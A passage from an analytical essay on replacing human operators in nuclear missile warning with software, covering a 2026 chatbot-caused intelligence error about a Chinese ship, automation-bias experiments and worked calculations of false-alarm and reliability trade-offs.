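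Better models could prevent much of the double counting, especially if they keep the record of sources that DIU has asked for. But even a good model could not prevent a common-cause failure, in which a bad update, an intruder or a programming error affects every source that passes through the same program. FORGE has a smaller version of this risk. Space Operations Command expects it to process data from SBIRS and from new satellites in several orbits, so a fault in its software could affect data from all of them, though the ground radars would remain a separate check.

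The best protection is to keep some of the data out of the shared program. A direct feed from the sensors, like the one the Strategic Air Command had in 1980 but with its own software and display, would let an operator check a merged alert. The check would take longer than five seconds, so the procedures would have to allow time for it.

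## The 2026 Chinese ship report and experiments on trust in automated advice

A separate sensor feed protects against faulty software only if operators check it and are willing to believe it over the software. In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, people in the US military accepted a chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship and came close to acting on it. Although the incident did not involve missile warning, it shows how a machine's error can pass through several people in a military organisation. Experiments since the 1990s help explain why this happens.

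### The report about the ship

On 18 September, CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), about an intelligence report that had circulated in the military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. American forces began preparing to intercept it. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely and found that an analyst had produced it with AI and that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

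Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) gives CNN's account of how the error arose. The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, received intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii and gave it to a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, such as intercepted communications, and reached the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the conclusion into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

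The story rests on anonymous sources. Four people told CNN about the plans to intercept the ship. According to passages reprinted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two sources said military aircraft were already in the air. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The claim about war may be an exaggeration. Boarding a Chinese ship because of a false report would have been a serious provocation, but China could have responded with a protest.

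According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying and did not say where it was going. It is also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a government system. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

The biggest gap in the account is how officials found the error, which *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) describes as unknown. If the military always reviews the underlying intelligence before it boards a ship, the same safeguard would probably work again. But if someone just happened to be suspicious, the outcome next time could depend on who is on duty, as it may have in the Soviet false alarm of 1983.

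### People at every step

The chatbot made the original error, but people decided what to do with its answer:

| Step | What people did | Effect on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying the cargo | The analyst asked a chatbot and accepted its answer | Let it in |
| Writing the report | The analyst had AI put the answer into the standard format | Made it look more reliable |
| Circulating the report | The analyst sent it to others in the military | Spread it |
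| Preparing the operation | Forces got ready to board the ship | Acted on it |
| Looking again | Officials examined the report more closely | Stopped it |

Removing the analyst would not have helped if the chatbot's answer had gone straight to the same readers, and the operation would have gone ahead if the officials who looked again had been removed. The case therefore gives little support for removing people, but it also shows that a person at the first step may provide no protection.

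An analyst without a chatbot might have misread the manifest too. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who now runs wargames at Stanford, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who did not explain how uncertain their information was. But she thinks "with AI, it's so much easier to be confident in the assessment", and harder to see where the data came from.

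The standard format probably made this worse. Before AI, a person had to know the subject fairly well to write a convincing intelligence report, so a convincing report was some evidence that someone competent had thought about it. Software can now produce a report in the same format in seconds, whether or not anyone has checked the contents. Schuler (2026) adds in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying information from AI.

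Keating calls the incident an apparent "textbook example" of automation bias. That is plausible, but nobody has said whether the analyst had evidence that contradicted the chatbot or tried to check its answer. It is also unknown how many other AI-assisted reports were right and how many errors went unnoticed. Experimenters can count both the correct answers and the unnoticed errors because they decide when the machine gives a wrong answer.

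### Students with perfect gauges

In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment on how well people monitor a computer. The details are in Skitka's report to NASA, in *Automation*. Eighty students flew a simple simulated aircraft. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, which took most of their attention, and pressed buttons when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to do.

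The experimenters told the students with the aid that it could be wrong but that their gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students could have caught every mistake by checking the gauges or the map.

The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for those without it. Psychologists call it an omission error when a person overlooks something because the machine did not flag it. The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), and nearly a quarter followed all six. Following a wrong instruction is a commission error.

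Even so, the aid improved the students' total score. The averages in Skitka's report make it possible to work out where they gained and lost:

| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Stayed silent | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

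The aid added about eleven correct responses when it was right and lost about six when it failed. If every mistake is equally bad, the students did better with the aid. But if a mistake caused by the aid's failure is more than about 1.8 times as bad as an ordinary one, they would have been better off without it. Weighting mistakes unequally is closer to the real choice in missile warning, because most events are routine launches or harmless heat, while wrongly confirming an attack could be disastrous.

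The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. It announced 94% of events, but their average guess was 81%. Doubting a machine's overall reliability evidently does not make people check its individual outputs. Students who felt that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

Students in a laboratory have little at stake, but professional pilots have made similar mistakes in simulators. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a test in which a cockpit computer falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, then wrote in a questionnaire that the computer's message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Asking operators whether they would verify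 an alert is therefore a poor way to predict their behavior.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that some pilots also "remembered" seeing confirming signs that they had expected but that were absent. Members of the Vincennes crew may have done something similar when they recalled that a climbing airliner was descending. If so, an operator's account of having checked the radar may be unreliable, and investigators need a recording of what was on the screen.

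### Does a second person help?

Skitka's group then tested several remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. One group heard that they could check the aid's instructions, a second heard that they had to, and a third learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

Neither the second person nor the word "Verify" made a significant difference to either kind of error. Telling students that they must check did not significantly reduce their errors. Only the training about the errors themselves had an effect. Students who received it followed 2.59 of six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, but they overlooked about as many unannounced events as everyone else.

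The second person's failure in the experiment does not necessarily count against Hawaii's rule that two officers must approve a missile alert, because the two situations differ. In Hawaii, the other officers had heard the word "exercise" and did not share the mistaken belief. In the experiment, both students saw the same instructions from the same aid, and the second also had multiplication problems to solve. Adding a person probably helps when that person has different information or a different way of judging it, but helps much less when both people are reading the same screen.

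Holding operators accountable, for example by threatening them with an investigation, would not necessarily make them careful. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who felt personally accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. But when the experimenters made pilots accountable, performance did not change significantly. The first result may be because careful people are more likely to feel accountable.

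### Overruling a machine that is right

The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than they are. In a warning system, this could lead an operator to dismiss a real attack that the software had detected, or to report an attack after the software had correctly classified a track as harmless.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses the Vincennes as an example and says that Aegis correctly identified the airliner but the crew rejected the identification. This is not quite accurate. Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, and the crew seem to have misread or misreported its data rather than rejected it.

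Better evidence comes from experiments that measure how well people and AI perform alone and together. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 such experiments published between 2020 and 2023. To compare different tasks, they divided each difference in performance by how widely scores varied and corrected for small samples. On this scale, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

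People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. If scores follow a bell curve, an average combined result would rank at about the 41st percentile of results from the better one working alone. In many of these tasks, an organisation would have done better by using only the person or only the AI.

Which to leave out depends on who is better at the job. Where people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved on their performance by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding people reduced its performance by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one set of experiments that used the same design for different tasks:

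| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% correct | 73% | 90% |

People could hardly tell fake reviews from real ones, so they presumably could not tell when the AI had misjudged a review, and their corrections made the results slightly worse. They were good at identifying birds, however, and could tell when to use the AI's answer.

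This is the best experimental argument for removing operators from sorting tracks. If software becomes clearly better than people at telling a rocket motor from a forest fire, an operator who can overrule it may well lower average accuracy. Judging whether an attack is under way is different, because there are no real attacks on which to compare software with people.

Average accuracy also counts every mistake equally. An operator who wrongly overrules the software on ten harmless test launches but rightly overrules it on one false attack would score badly and still be well worth having. Most of the experiments measured average accuracy on ordinary cases, so they provide little evidence about how often people catch a machine's worst mistakes, which are rare.

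### The same pattern with newer AI

The 2024 analysis mostly covered older kinds of AI, so its results could have gone out of date quickly. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. They used AI agents to find and read the studies, and had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers by 26 October 2026. Almost none of these were in the earlier analysis.

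The pattern was much the same. People with generative AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. The 0.35 figure rests on only 171 results, because few experimenters tested the AI by itself. The gap is somewhat larger than the earlier 0.23, but the margins of error overlap, so there may have been no real change. The AI agents could also have misread some papers, and people checked only thirty papers at each stage.

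Experiments take time to run and publish, so many of the 420 papers presumably tested weaker models than those available now. The papers therefore probably understate the problem. If current models outperform people on more tasks, people can make the result worse on more tasks by overruling the models.

People and AI did better together when they divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues had found only three experiments with a fixed division of work. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision, which is what "a human in the loop" usually means. The newer result is only a correlation, but it suggests that this arrangement may be a poor one.

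### Experience, workload and time

The same person can trust a machine too much in one situation and too little in another. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) examines why, using an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants decided whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then usually received advice that the researchers described as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

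Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from the AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and how often they had used it. People with the least background changed their answers about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with somewhat more and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. The differences are modest, though, and changing an answer is not always a mistake, because the advice could be right.

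Workload had a clearer effect. People changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, and less often if they had done well in practice. It makes sense to rely more on advice when a task is hard. In a warning centre, however, a large raid, real or simulated, would make the operators' task harder and also be the situation least like the software's training data. Operators would therefore rely more on the software when its advice was least reliable.

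The experiment cannot show how much of this came from time pressure. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to look at each aircraft, but the harder rounds also hid more of it.

Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 US Army cadets at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds with an AI adviser, and the civilians did so in 9.0%. The advice was wrong in only about half of those rounds. The estimates for rounds with wrong advice are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores.

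That is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may be the reason, though they acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Other differences between the groups could also explain the result. The civilians got only 52% right in practice, barely better than chance, while the cadets got 77%. Adjusting for practice scores may not fully account for this gap, because the civilians may also have been paying less attention. The civilians had also taken the test in 2022, when fewer people had experience with AI. Finally, the cadets were answering a survey for a small amount of course credit, so their answers may not show how officers would behave on a night shift.

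Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure looks doubtful because the analysis seems to include many rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer. But the 236 cadets played five easy rounds each, with AI advice in about 44% of them. That makes about 520 rounds with advice, and the analysis covers 516.

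A system's record also affects how much people trust it. Horowitz and Kahn cite earlier research in which people distrusted a system that had failed once, even if it was normally very reliable. But Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. This supports Podvig's suspicion that operators may question a good warning system less than a poor one. Adding an operator may therefore reduce the total risk less than one would calculate from the separate error rates of operator and software.

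### How the machine shows its uncertainty

One way to help people decide when to trust a machine is to show them how certain its advice is. The cadets responded to information of this kind, changing their answers 8.5% of the time when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing and 4.6% of the time when they read that testing was still going on. This information made almost no difference to the civilians in the comparison group.

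The evidence about confidence scores and explanations is mixed. In the 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither made a significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In 2026 they found that people gained more from AI that explained its answers, though they could not tell whether the explanations were the cause. The Pentagon asked for both in its September request for missile warning software, but neither is certain to help the operators much.

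One reason may be that a score gives people nothing specific to check. An operator would find it more useful to read that the satellite has detected five launches, that the radars should detect warheads in six minutes, and that the sun is near the satellite's line of sight. The operator could then look for something specific. Similarly, the ship report would have been more useful to its readers if it had listed which documents indicated nuclear components and which part was the chatbot's inference.

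### Making the operator's check a real one

An operator who approves nearly everything the software reports adds delay and very little protection, as happened with the Patriot crews in 2003. Such an operator may even make things worse, because other people assume that somebody has checked the reports. The ship report probably seemed more trustworthy with an analyst behind it than it would have as raw chatbot output.

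Defenders of human operators can reply that this describes badly designed jobs, and that training, independent data and protected time would restore the operator's value. There is some evidence for each of these measures, but it is limited.

Skitka's students followed about a third fewer wrong instructions when they were trained about automation bias, but they still followed 43% of them. The training did not help them notice events that the aid failed to announce. Training operators to question warnings is therefore more likely to prevent a false alarm than to help them detect a missile that the software missed.

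Independent data is necessary but not sufficient, since Skitka's students had perfectly accurate gauges and often did not use them. The American officers who rejected the false alerts in 1979 and 1980 did use their sensor data, perhaps partly because people at separate command posts had to get on a call and compare what they saw.

A modern crew could copy this by dividing the work. One operator would read the satellite and radar data and record a judgement before seeing the software's assessment, then compare the two. Horowitz and Kahn's respondents also had to answer before they received advice, and even the civilians in the later comparison followed wrong advice much less often than Skitka's students did. The tasks were too different for this to prove much, but testing the idea with real warning crews would be inexpensive.

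Time is the hardest of the three to provide. A ship moves slowly enough for officials to go back to the original intelligence, but American warning teams have only three or four minutes to assess a missile. Faster software would help only if commanders let operators use the time saved for an independent check.

To measure whether their operators help, commanders could also put wrong verdicts into exercises, on a computer with no connection to the live system, and count how many the crews catch. Real failures should be too rare to provide enough examples or practice. The results would probably overstate the operators' performance somewhat, because people who know they are in an exercise are more likely to look for a trick than people halfway through a quiet night shift.

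## A worked calculation of error with and without an operator

Commanders could measure what share of a machine's errors an operator lets through by planting wrong verdicts in exercises. They would also need to know how often the machine errs, how often people cause false alarms themselves, and how often the operator's replacement would err to work out whether removing the operator would reduce false alarms. Nobody has published these rates for nuclear warning, so the numbers below are illustrations unless a source is given, used to find which quantities matter most.

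### How strong the evidence of an attack must be

Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on the United States is 1 in 1,000 each year. For comparison, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) asked 110 experts and 41 forecasters with strong records how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5% among the experts, or about 1 in 400 a year, and 1% among the forecasters, or about 1 in 2,000 a year. Both answers cover wars between any countries.

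NORAD's officers evaluated 78 possible threats in 1979. If a year brings 78 such events, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that they include an attack, then each event has about a 1 in 78,000 chance of being an attack. A sensor reading that is 1,000 times as likely in an attack as in a harmless event multiplies those odds by 1,000, so the evidence has to favour an attack by about 78,000 to 1 to make the odds even.

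Now suppose that satellites and radars each detect every attack, and that each also raises a false alert in 1 of every 1,000 harmless events:

| Evidence (illustration) | How strongly it favours an attack | Chance that the event is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 in 78,000 |
| Satellite alert | 1,000 to 1 | 1.3% |
| Satellite and radar alerts, independent of each other | 1,000,000 to 1 | 93% |
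| The same two alerts, when a shared fault produces both in 1 of every 10,000 harmless events | Just under 10,000 to 1 | 11% |

Nearly 99% of alerts would be false from a satellite that wrongly flags one harmless event in a thousand, because real attacks are much rarer than harmless events. When a second sensor also reports an attack, an attack becomes the likely explanation, as dual phenomenology intends. Including a small chance of a common-cause failure, in which both sensors are wrong for the same reason, removes most of that benefit.

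*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) gives yearly counts ranging from 43 to 255 between 1977 and 1983, so 78 was not typical of every year. A change in the political situation would affect the result far more than this variation. Suppose that in a crisis the chance of attack within the week is 1 in 20, and the week brings the usual one or two ambiguous events. The same satellite alert would then mean a 97% chance of attack. If people are exaggerating the danger and the true chance is 1 in 2,000, the correct figure is 25%.

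American procedure once included something like this adjustment. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair, who wrote that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that any two of them justified high confidence in an attack. In a crisis, intelligence could already have indicated an attack, so a single false alarm from a satellite or radar would have been enough to justify high confidence. NORAD was also prepared to treat an unexplained sensor failure in a crisis as a sign of attack.

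### What a better filter changes

The Space Force's proposed filter would cut false tracks from about 1,200 for each real launch to 240. A track on an operator's screen would then have a 1 in 241 chance of being a launch, up from 1 in 1,201. The operator would have a fifth as many false tracks to dismiss, and could reach the same confidence that a track was a launch with evidence a fifth as strong.

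The filter would not change the chance that a genuine launch is the start of an attack, whether it left 1,200 false tracks, 240 or none. Suppose the satellites detect 5,000 launches a year, nearly all of them tests or missiles fired in other countries' wars. With the same 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of attack, each launch has about a 1 in 5 million chance of being the start of one.

False alarms might also fall by much less than 80%, because a filter will mostly discard the tracks that are easiest to recognise as harmless. Suppose an operator would have a one in a million chance of wrongly reporting each of the 960 tracks the filter discards, but a one in 10,000 chance for each of the 240 it keeps. The filter then cuts false alarms by only 4%.

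It also would not have stopped any of the four alerts that led to Threat Assessment Conferences in 1979 and 1980, because none of them began with a false infrared track. It could have stopped the Soviet false alarm of 1983 if its training had covered sunlight on clouds.

### When removing the operator reduces false alarms

Let m be the number of times a year that the machine wrongly indicates an attack, q the share of those errors that the operator passes on, and h the number of false alarms a year that people cause themselves. Then:

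False alarms per year with an operator = m × q + h

Without an operator, the false alarm rate is m′, the rate of whatever replaces the old arrangement. Removing the operator reduces false alarms only if m′ is smaller than m × q + h, the rate with an operator. If the machine stays the same, m′ equals m, and removing the operator helps only if people cause more false alarms than they stop.

In this example, removing the operator increases the number of false alarms. The machine makes two errors a year, the operator fails to catch 5% of them, and people cause one false alarm every 50 years. The total is 2 × 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.12 false alarms a year, or about one every eight years. A replacement with no operator that errs once every two years would make a quarter as many errors as the old machine, but it would produce about four times as many false alarms as the old machine and operator together.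 To match their rate, it would have to make about one-seventeenth as many errors as the old machine.

The result reverses in an office like Hawaii's, where the officers had little information for questioning a warning. Suppose one incoming warning a century is wrong, the officer passes on 90% of wrong warnings, and people cause a false alarm every ten years. The total is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.109 false alarms a year. Software that produced one false alarm every 50 years would cut that by about four-fifths.

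But if a second officer's approval blocks 19 of every 20 alarms that people cause, the total with operators falls to 0.014 a year, or one every 71 years, and the software is now slightly worse.

Mistakes by the people who test, update and repair the software belong in m′, where no operator is left to catch them.

Even a mediocre machine can help in some jobs where people make many errors. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give the example of robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the existing risk. Surgeons' error rates are much easier to measure than those of missile warning crews, though, because surgeons operate every day and their patients' outcomes are usually known.

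### When people and machines fail together

If a machine and its operator each fail 1 time in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will fail 1 time in a million. If the operator instead accepts half of the machine's errors, both will fail 1 time in 2,000, which is 500 times as often. There is reason to worry about this, since students in Linda Skitka's experiment followed 65% of a computer's wrong instructions.

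The table uses the first example again, in which the machine errs twice a year and people cause one false alarm every 50 years:

| Share of machine errors the operator passes (illustration) | False alarms a year with the operator | Removal helps if the replacement errs less than once every |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.022 | 45 years |
| 5% | 0.12 | 8 years |
| 50% | 1.02 | 12 months |
| 65% | 1.32 | 9 months |

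An operator who defers to the machine is therefore easy to replace, though making that operator more independent might be cheaper than building software good enough to work alone.

Improving the machine can also make the operator less useful. If a new model makes a quarter as many errors, but its good record leads the operator to pass 20% of them instead of 5%, the same number of errors get through.

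People and machines can fail together even when neither influences the other. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, a separately written program is more likely to fail too. Suppose 1 event in 100 is hard, and the machine and the operator each misjudge a tenth of the hard events and none of the easy ones. Each fails 1 time in 1,000 overall, but both fail together 1 time in 10,000, which is 100 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. Sunlight on clouds was probably a hard input.

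Replacing the operator with a second program would not avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases. On average, a version failed on 7 cases in 10,000. Several versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

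Testing can easily miss shared failures that are rare but important. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours, so if their failures were independent, both would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true rate is once in 10 million hours, the system fails a thousand times as often as its designers think, and a century of testing would probably not reveal the difference.

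### What the operator's veto costs

An operator who can stop a false alarm can also stop a real attack warning. Suppose the machine misses 1% of attacks and the operator wrongly dismisses 10% of the attacks it reports. Together they miss 10.9% of attacks. An automated replacement that detects attacks as well as the old machine would miss 1%. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 1,000 per year, removing the operator would prevent about one missed attack every 10,000 years.

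In the first example, removal also adds 0.38 false alarms a year. Over the same 10,000 years, that comes to about 3,800 extra false alarms for each missed attack avoided. Commanders and the president would stop most of them, but nobody knows what share:

- If 1 in 1,000 false alarms led to a mistaken nuclear launch, removal would cause nearly four mistaken launches for each missed attack it prevented. It would be worthwhile only if a missed attack was about four times as bad as a mistaken launch.
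- If the share was 1 in 100,000, removal would be worthwhile unless a mistaken launch was more than 26 times as bad as a missed attack.

A mistaken launch would start a nuclear war. If the system misses an attack, the enemy has already started one, so the harm from the error is the loss of whatever a timely warning could have saved, such as people who might have taken shelter or bombers and missiles still on the ground. A mistaken launch therefore seems much worse, but someone who believes the country's ability to retaliate depends on those missiles could reasonably disagree.

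The best reply in favor of removing operators is that it might deter attacks. As *Out of the Loop Again* points out, missed attacks may make a first strike more likely to succeed, so an enemy who expects operators to hesitate might be more willing to try one. If removing operators lowered the yearly chance of attack by a tenth, it would prevent one attack every 10,000 years, in addition to the missed attack. But removing them could also raise the chance of attack, because an enemy who feared a mistaken launch might strike first.

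Delay can also turn a correct decision into a missed attack. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) models when an intelligence analyst should alert a superior and treats the time that response plans require as part of the decision.

Littlewood and Strigini argue that when any alarm system is replaced, the effect on risk depends on the mix of false and missed alarms, the display and the operators' training. The effect is therefore fairly easy to assess only when the new system behaves almost exactly like the old one. Software that removes an operator behaves very differently, so its effect on risk is harder to assess.

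### How much testing can prove

Suppose the military wants to show that a replacement would cause fewer than one false alarm every 1,000 years. The obvious test is to run it beside the existing system, without letting it send warnings, and wait to see whether it produces any false alarms.

If false alarms occur at random at a steady rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when r × T is about 3. A test of T years without a false alarm therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3/T a year. Ten years without a false alarm would show that the rate is below about 0.3 a year. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 years would take about 3,000 years without a false alarm.

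Aircraft designers have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a flight system whose chance of failing in ten hours must be no more than one in a billion. On average, a single copy that just met this standard would run for more than a million years before failing, and with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years.

Extra copies would help even less in missile warning. Ten copies of a warning program would receive the same observations, including the same odd reflections, so they would provide little more evidence than one, whereas ten aircraft fly through different weather.

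Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a different method. If an observer has no earlier knowledge of a program and sees it run for some period without failing, there is only an even chance that it will run for the same length of time again without failing. Fixing faults helps less and less, because the remaining ones rarely cause errors. In some large systems they cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

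A fix can also introduce a new fault, so evidence from before an update does not fully apply to the new version. SciTec plans four more major FORGE deliveries in two years, which would leave about six months for each version. Six months without a false alarm would support only the conclusion that a version averages fewer than six false alarms a year.

The operators have no 3,000-year record either. Barrett and colleagues knew of no Missile Attack Conference, the conference level that includes the president, in the United States during the 37 years they considered. That record supports only the claim that false alarms reach this level less than about 0.08 times a year, or once every 12 years. The existing system has those decades of use as evidence, while a replacement would have to build a new record unless its designers had other strong evidence.

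Because of this limit, British nuclear industry guidelines from the early 1990s ruled out assuming that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini describe the result as a return to separate safety mechanisms. If warning software failed at that rate and handled 78 events a year, it would cause a false alarm about every 128 years. Reducing that to one in 1,000 years would require a second check that stopped seven out of eight of those errors. An operator with an independent display might stop that many, and the software would then need far less proof of reliability than if it worked alone.

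Some researchers are less pessimistic about measuring reliability. Ashmore (2014), writing from a British defence laboratory, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that it is possible in at least one meaningful case, though unlikely to be practical in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, also reject a single numerical limit for all software. What engineers can prove depends on how simple the system is and what evidence they can collect.

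### What simulation can add

Simulation shortens testing most for systems that receive few inputs, because a computer can skip the time between them. If each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that meeting their one-in-a-billion standard would require over a million years of testing for a program that receives ten inputs a second, but only 16 days for one that receives one input a month. They warn that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that someone must also check whether each answer is right.

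Ambiguous warning events are rare enough that a test could cover three thousand years of them. At 78 events a year, that is 234,000 events. A computer could process them all in two weeks at five seconds an event, the Pentagon's limit for the software it requested in September. Operators could take the same test. If each event took three minutes, 100 operators splitting the events would need about 117 hours each.

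Simulation can supply enough test events, but engineers still have to show that the events are realistic. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that faster computers had made very extensive testing feasible, and that the main doubts were now about the test equipment and the method of deciding which answers are correct.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the simulation omits some kind of event that happens every 20 years and always fools the software. That possibility alone adds an expected 0.005 false alarms a year, or one every 200 years. Running another million simulated events would not reduce this rate.

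Engineers can simulate many variations of the known causes of past false alarms. A program that failed these tests would be unfit to replace a human operator. A perfect score would be weaker evidence that the program is fit, because the next false alarm may have a cause that nobody has simulated.

### Published estimates of accidental nuclear war

Barrett and colleagues made one of the most detailed attempts to calculate how often a false alarm would lead to war between the United States and Russia. They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that must combine to cause a disaster. In their model, false alarms occur at the American rates of 1977 to 1983, some reach the national leader, and the leader sometimes responds by launching. During a crisis, a minor alert that nobody resolves in time can also reach the leader. They ran the model 10,000 times, each time drawing a new value for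 each uncertain quantity from a range.

The median result was a 0.9% chance of war each year, and 90% of the results fell between 0.02% and 7%, a 350-fold range. If leaders would never believe a false alarm outside a crisis, the median drops to 0.3% and the range widens.

The estimates for human decisions are the weakest, as the researchers acknowledge. No leader has launched in response to a false alarm, so they started by treating every probability of launch as equally likely and lowered their estimate for each alarm that ended peacefully. They knew of one case in which a leader had considered launching, the Norwegian rocket of 1995. With one case, the average launch probability is one in three. If Boris Yeltsin never received that alert, as Pavel Podvig suspects, there are no cases and the average rises to one in two. The researchers advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends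 than to particular results.

The false alarm data are also uncertain. The model assumes that each year had either no Threat Assessment Conferences or two, but William Odom had counted three by June 1978.

Other estimates cover more than false alarms, so they should be higher:

| Estimate | What it covers | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues | US-Russian war caused by a false alarm | 0.9% (median) |
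| Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?* | Nuclear war by any of three routes, over 66 years | At least 1%, converted from "greater than 50 percent" for the whole period |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | At least 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons before 2045 | About 0.25% |
| Williams and colleagues, forecasters | The same | About 0.05% |

The experts' figure for nuclear catastrophe from all causes is less than a third of the fault tree's median for false alarms alone, and the forecasters' figure is lower still. At least one of these estimates must be badly wrong, unless most wars started by false alarms would kill fewer than 10 million people. The historical record cannot show which estimate is wrong, because 37 years without such a war are compatible with any yearly chance up to about 8%.

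Skilled forecasters can disagree even more widely about a specific event. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) reports that in March 2022 eight of them estimated a person's chance of dying from a Russian nuclear explosion over London in the next month. The highest estimate was four million times the lowest. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett's *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (2018) gathers 60 historical incidents for a broader model but does not give a probability.

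Such models are more useful for comparing policies. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) questions the value of an overall estimate for policy but recommends risk analysis for narrower questions, such as how much a design change would reduce a risk. In the fault tree, for example, the median risk falls from 0.9% to 0.3% if both countries keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, because people then have more time to resolve a false alarm.

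Cutting the number of false alarms reduces the modelled risk by less than one might expect, partly because, under this method, fewer past alarms also mean less evidence that people reliably reject them.

Comparing warning systems with and without operators can likewise avoid some of the uncertainty about war. In the first example, removing the operator quadruples the number of false alarms, whatever share of them would lead to a launch.

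## Why changes to warning systems need extra scrutiny

New software that makes fewer errors than the old machine can still cause more false alarms if it replaces the operator who caught most of the machine's errors. A commander could easily approve such a change because the machine's improvement is easier to measure than the effect of losing the operator. The reasons given for extra scrutiny of warning systems vary in strength.

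### Rare errors that nobody can undo

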